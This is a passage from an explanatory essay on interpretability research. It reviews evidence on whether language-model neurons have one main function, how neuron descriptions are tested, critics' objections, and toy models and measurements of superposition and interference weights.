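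Expert neurons can also look more selective than they are. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If these are mostly from computer code, its strongest activations will all be on code, even if it would also respond strongly to poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, but the group hasn't run this check there. Sorting can't affect Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

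None of this measures how many jobs a neuron has, despite the post's title. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each of them had exactly one mode. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

### Can a description predict the neuron?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each one. They gave each description to a judge model that had no access to the neuron itself. When the alternatives were random texts, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

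Random text makes this test easy. Few random passages mention anywhere in the American West, so the description "places in the American West" would score nearly as well as "Colorado". A harder test would be to have the judge separate passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. Accuracy of 95% is also far too low for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of each kind, the judge will flag about 50 passages wrongly for every one it flags correctly.

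In the second test, the judge simulated the neuron by using the description to guess its strong activations token by token. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss, and the guesses reversed 73% of the recoverable part of that increase. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, the simulation would have recovered about 0.006. Unlike the correlation score that Bills and colleagues used, this measure gives most weight to the tokens where the neuron affects the model's predictions.

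Both tests mainly check the input half of a mode, because they leave the neuron's real write vector in place, as did the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues tried. The evidence that a mode includes one kind of use comes from tracing the downstream neurons.

In a third test, new text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like the optimized pictures of cats, though, each text shows one thing that a neuron responds to, and other triggers may go unnoticed.

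### Which texts the neurons were reading

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, argued that the results depend on the texts used. Researchers want to interpret models partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has yet seen, and a method that explains well-known behaviour in familiar text may help little with that. The post proposes as a standard that an explanation should reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

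Shone and Dunlap list this objection among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons: a neuron's explanation can change when the dataset changes. A neuron may have one mode in encyclopedia articles and another in program code, and an audit that used only encyclopedia articles would find only the first.

testingthewaters suggests several kinds of text that would strain the method. One is a prompt with a made-up random process, in which the model has to work out the rule from a list of observations. Others are gibberish, the odd tokens that make some models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The random process seems the most informative for counting jobs. No neuron can have learned that particular rule, so any neurons that help must be doing something general, such as copying or comparing, or else a familiar neuron must be serving a purpose that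 its description leaves out. Hoang and colleagues found that SAE features involved in copying had the least consistent effects of those they tested, which suggests that descriptions would fit worst here.

This criticism doesn't undermine the results for ordinary text, but it limits how broadly the "one main mode" claim applies. A count of modes always depends on the body of text examined, and adding texts can raise that count but not lower it.

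### The critics' replies

Several well-known researchers had rejected the broader message of Cammarata's essay by the time the companion paper appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary, relays their comments from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that the basic problems are still as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

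Potts made the comment in October, and it applies less to the November paper, which tests its descriptions by prediction and ablation. The other objections hold up better. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. One is the share of neurons that someone can label, and the other is a rough judgement of how much of the model's computation anyone can explain, which there is no agreed way to measure.

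Even if nearly every neuron had a label, we would still be far from understanding how the model works. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. If 3% of neurons were not understood, such a circuit would contain about eight of them on average. Labels for the other 249 would still not explain how the neurons combine, which the Dallas study had to work out by intervening on whole groups. Labels are useful, but Nanda's complaint about "readable" is fair if the word is supposed to cover how neurons work together as well as what each one does.

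Cammarata has conceded much of this. *Media Monitor* reports him as saying that the good news has limits and is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Even if each neuron had only one job, the connections between neurons could still be hard to follow, because neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream, which may hold more features than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons.

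## What superposition predicts for each side of a neuron

Linsefors's distinction between the stream and the neurons matters because crowding in each would affect a neuron differently. If the stream holds more features than it has dimensions, even a neuron with a single function receives a slightly noisy input, and its write vector overlaps with some unrelated features. If circuits share neurons, a neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. People can easily mistake evidence of crowding in the stream for evidence that neurons are mixtures. For example, the best-known experiment on superposition mainly concerns something much closer to the stream than to the neurons.

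### Squeezing features into fewer dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition pays. Each input is a list *x* of numbers that stand for features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to recover it:

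*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction along which *h* stores one feature, and *W*ᵀ*h* takes the dot product of *h* with each of these directions. Training minimises

loss = the sum, over all inputs and features, of *I*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

When the features were always active, the network stored only the most important ones, one for each dimension of *h*, at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions and later in more complicated shapes. A version without ReLU never stored extra features, however sparse they were.

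The smallest possible case, in which two equally important features share one dimension, shows why. If *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the network recovers the features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | Recovered *x*₁ | Recovered *x*₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.72 |

The features interfere only when both are active. Without ReLU, the network would recover *x*₂ as −0.8 in the first row, a squared error of 0.64 on an input with a single active feature.

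If each feature is active with probability *p*, both are active with probability *p*². When both are active, each of the two errors equals the smaller of the two values. The square of that value averages 1/6, so the average loss is *p*²/3. Storing *x*₁ perfectly and always guessing the average value of *x*₂ instead gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Sharing the dimension is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. For features that are active 5% of the time, sharing makes the loss about 19 times smaller.

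### Storing features and computing with them

The squeezed vector *h* has no activation function of its own, so it resembles the residual stream rather than a layer of neurons. These results make superposition in the stream plausible, but they don't show that the hidden units of a feed-forward layer are mixtures. The hidden units would be mixtures only if the network computed in superposition, with several circuits sharing each unit's nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in one limited case, with circuits that calculate absolute values.

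Later toy models have given conflicting results. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained one-layer ReLU networks to take a set of yes-or-no inputs, few of them on at once, and work out for every pair whether both were on. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, and the simplest solution would be a separate neuron for each. The networks instead learned a dense circuit that had only two weight values and computed all the pairs together, with some noise. They used this circuit only when the inputs were sparse enough. Neurons in such a circuit can respond to many different inputs. For example, a neuron that read 50 of the 100 inputs and fired whenever two of them were on would respond to 1,225 different pairs.

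*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examined another toy network, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Its advantage came from the target outputs, which accidentally mixed the inputs together. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. A surprisingly low loss is therefore not enough to show that neurons are sharing circuits.

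### Neurons that fire on unrelated phrases

The main early evidence from real language models came from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which used sparse probes to study seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from the activations of at most *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the property. If the probe needs more neurons, the property may be spread over several.

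In the early layers, some neurons fired on several unrelated word sequences. A shared last word explained the *press* neuron in the Wikipedia model, but it can't explain these neurons because their sequences ended in different tokens. No single neuron reliably identified the phrase "social security", but a few together did.

For example, suppose that one in 10,000 two-word phrases is "social security", and that three neurons each fire on it and, independently, on 2% of all other phrases. When one of them fires, the phrase is "social security" only 0.5% of the time. When all three fire, it is "social security" 93% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases found. On that score, one neuron would get 0.01 and the three together would get 0.96.

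Gurnee and colleagues' second piece of evidence came from the weights. In toy models, networks that use superposition tend to have large read weights and negative biases, which together let strong signals through and cut off weak interference. The researchers found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers. In the middle layers, many neurons each seemed to represent one thing, such as Python code, although the researchers cautioned that nobody could yet prove this.

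On a shared-output account, the phrases that activate one of these early neurons should have similar continuations. *Number* often follows "social security", so the neuron's other phrases might include "mobile phone" and "credit card". Ablating the neuron should then make *number* less likely after all of them. If the neuron is in superposition, ablating it should slightly weaken a different prediction after each phrase. The effect should be slight because the other neurons in each combination would still support the correct prediction. Sparse probes measure only which inputs activate a neuron, so they can't distinguish between these accounts.

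A later neuron that responded to the "social security" combination, but not to its members separately, would be strong evidence for superposition. A probe can't replace that evidence, because the researchers built it themselves and it can pick out a phrase from neurons that the model never combines. Cammarata raised the same problem about the car signal in InceptionV1, which no later neuron seemed to recover.

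### Why writing may be cleaner than reading

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, expects the two sides of a neuron to differ in networks that compute in superposition. The read weights can be a sum of many parts, each belonging to a different circuit. But he mostly doesn't expect the write weights to be a sum of parts that each send one circuit's result back to the stream, because that is extremely noisy. He originally assumed otherwise but changed his mind after Linsefors pointed out the error.

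The noise is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose each circuit uses *s* neurons, and each neuron belongs to *k* circuits and writes a fraction 1/*s* of the output of each. When one circuit is active, its neurons together write its full output, a vector of length 1. They also write *s* × (*k* − 1) stray pieces of length 1/*s*. If these point in unrelated directions, their combined length is

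noise = √((*k* − 1) / *s*)

With four neurons per circuit and five circuits per neuron, the noise is as long as the signal. Raising the number of circuits per neuron to 101 makes the noise five times as long as the signal.

Mixed read weights cause less trouble because the activation function comes directly after them. If a neuron picks up faint traces of inactive circuits, the activation function can set them to zero, as ReLU did in the two-feature example. No activation function filters the write vectors before they are added to the stream, so their unrelated parts are added too, and every later layer has to read its input despite them.

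A single later neuron receives much less noise than the formula suggests, because it reads only one direction. In a stream with *d* dimensions it picks up roughly 1/√*d* of the noise, so with 4,096 dimensions, noise five times as long as the signal shrinks to about 8% of the signal's length. This is why the layers that Garcia and colleagues constructed can return the right fact even though every write vector mixes all the answers. Noise is a bigger problem when many circuits are active or when one layer's noisy output becomes the next layer's input. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected an earlier scheme for compressing many small networks into one large one. The original calculations mishandled how errors pass through several layers, and under that scheme the errors grow out of control.

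If Bushnaq is right, a neuron could fire in contexts that belong to many circuits without writing a mixture of their results. We would then need a long list to describe what activates the neuron, but could describe its output briefly. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

However, a write vector that isn't a mixture doesn't have to mean anything by itself. Suppose three neurons each write along a direction of their own, and three circuits each use two of them:

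| Circuit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires | fires | – |
| B | – | fires | fires |
| C | fires | – | fires |

A later neuron can detect circuit A by reading the directions of neurons 1 and 2 and firing only if both are present. The write vector of neuron 2 then only indicates that neuron 2 fired, and the logit lens would show no theme in it. Later layers use this single direction for two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq's argument therefore allows for neurons like the one that promotes *John* in two unrelated contexts, but it doesn't predict them, because those neurons also need both contexts to call for the same word.

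One objection to the whole argument is that interference may be useful. Some features tend to be relevant together, and a network could arrange for those to overlap. If *marmalade* overlaps with *jam*, a neuron that promotes *jam* at breakfast does little harm by also promoting *marmalade*. Bushnaq accepts that the arrangement of features matters, but doubts that interference between circuits can be helpful in general. If it were, he would see that as strong evidence that superposition is the wrong description of the network. His view is close to Cammarata's on this last point, because a neuron that combines features with related meanings is not an arbitrary mixture.

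### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

Linsefors goes further and doubts that neurons share circuits much at all. Her claim is about well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since compression has no benefit when a network has spare capacity.

Her first reason is that a network that used superposition everywhere would have too much interference. She thinks correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Any neurons used to correct them would be unavailable for other work.

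She also sees much more need for compression in the stream than in the feed-forward layers. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons but only 4,096 stream dimensions, or one for every 112 neurons. The neurons don't all fire at once, and many write related things, but the stream also has to carry the tokens themselves and everything the attention layers add. A feed-forward layer only has to hold its own results until it writes them to the stream.

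Her remaining reason is a result from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights down into simpler components. VPD finds fewer feed-forward components in use than there are neurons. Computing in superposition should produce the opposite, since its purpose is to fit in more circuits than there are neurons. This evidence relies on VPD finding every circuit, and the method might miss rare ones. Someone who already believed in superposition could take the low count as a sign that the method is faulty.

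This position is consistent with language models knowing more facts than they have neurons. Neurons don't have to share, because each fact doesn't need its own neuron. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each of 30 American cities and one for each of four sports. The Chicago neuron promotes the names of all the city's teams, and the basketball neuron promotes the names of all basketball teams. When both fire, *Bulls* gets a boost from each, while any other team gets at most one. If every city has one team in each sport, 34 neurons are enough to identify 120 teams.

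Each of these neurons has one function that can be described in a short phrase. The facts are stored in the 240 connections between neurons and names, two for each team. The stream needs a direction for every name, so it may well be in superposition, but the layer represents only 34 features with 34 neurons.

This works because city and sport are useful properties in their own right. It would not work for arbitrary pairs, such as users and their passwords, which Garcia and colleagues' mixed neurons can store. How far Linsefors is right about facts may therefore depend on how many of the facts a model stores are arbitrary.

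### Connections that make the model worse

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the drawbacks of superposition in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied the weight matrices together to get the direct effect of every unit on every other. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model.

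In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts *E* after the token *IN*. But the largest virtual weight leading directly from *IN* to the output promotes *utions*, which never follows *IN* in the training data. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight, meaning that it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

Crowding makes connections like this hard to avoid. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines will be about 0.23. Even with error-free training, any given token would therefore probably overlap noticeably with some unrelated token.

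Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the prediction:

effectiveness = ½ × the average, over the text, of Var(*a*)

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance counts each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If a weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, the value is ½ × 0.000001 × 9, or 0.0000045. If it adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30%, the value is ½ × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.105. The smaller addition is over 20,000 times as effective. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Anthropic had found that this measure could separate real connections from interference in an earlier toy model, where the correct circuit was known in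 advance.

By these measures, the connection to *utions* is harmful but hardly matters. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from *IN*, because the rest of the model strongly suppresses *utions*. Sorting by effectiveness moves *E* up to second place, behind *T*, which follows *IN* more often than *E* does.

Large output weights were misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text has its largest output weights on the bytes that make up Chinese characters. But a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest output weights on tokens in Arabic script. Someone who applied the logit lens to this feature would conclude that its inputs and outputs were unrelated, but the Arabic tokens are so unlikely after French words that promoting them has little effect.

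Input weights can also be misleading. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. These weights are almost irrelevant because a contribution through attention nearly cancels them. The feature relies on attention to detect that the text is code, and strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens stop it from firing in the wrong place.

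Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In every family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07.

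What remains is still complex. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though some may have appeared so by chance. Keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units and that the same model would look sparser in better ones.

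### Measurements that could decide between them

These results are limited evidence against Linsefors's position. The connection from *IN* to *utions* runs from the token through the stream to the output without involving any neuron, so it is evidence of superposition in the stream, which she accepts. Her claim is also about well-trained networks, and this model was still improving when training stopped.

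The disagreement is about the neurons. Turner and colleagues start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic, and for that reason they scored the weights of transcoder features and not those of the neurons themselves. The fact that their transcoder has four times as many features as the layer has neurons isn't evidence either, because they chose that number. Several measurements could distinguish the two positions:

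| Measurement | If the neurons are in superposition too | If only the stream is |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate circuits in a feed-forward layer | more than its neurons | no more than its neurons |
| Predictions that suffer when one neuron is ablated in different contexts | unrelated | related |
| Helpful output weights of a single neuron | several unrelated groups | one group |
| Effect of adding neurons while the stream stays the same size | neurons respond to fewer unrelated things | neurons become more specialised versions of what they were |
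| Effect of widening the stream while the number of neurons stays the same | write vectors lose stray tokens, but neurons still have unrelated triggers | write vectors lose stray tokens, and few unrelated triggers remain |

The third measurement would be the easiest to make. Turner and colleagues' model has about 4.2 million connections from neurons to output tokens, and calculating helpfulness takes little compute for connections that lead directly to the output. If each neuron's helpful connections formed one recognisable group, the model would have crowded write vectors but no mixed neurons. The last two measurements require training new models. Cammarata's experiment with a ten-neuron layer was close to the fourth measurement, but the image network he used has no residual stream, so he could not vary stream size separately from the number of neurons.
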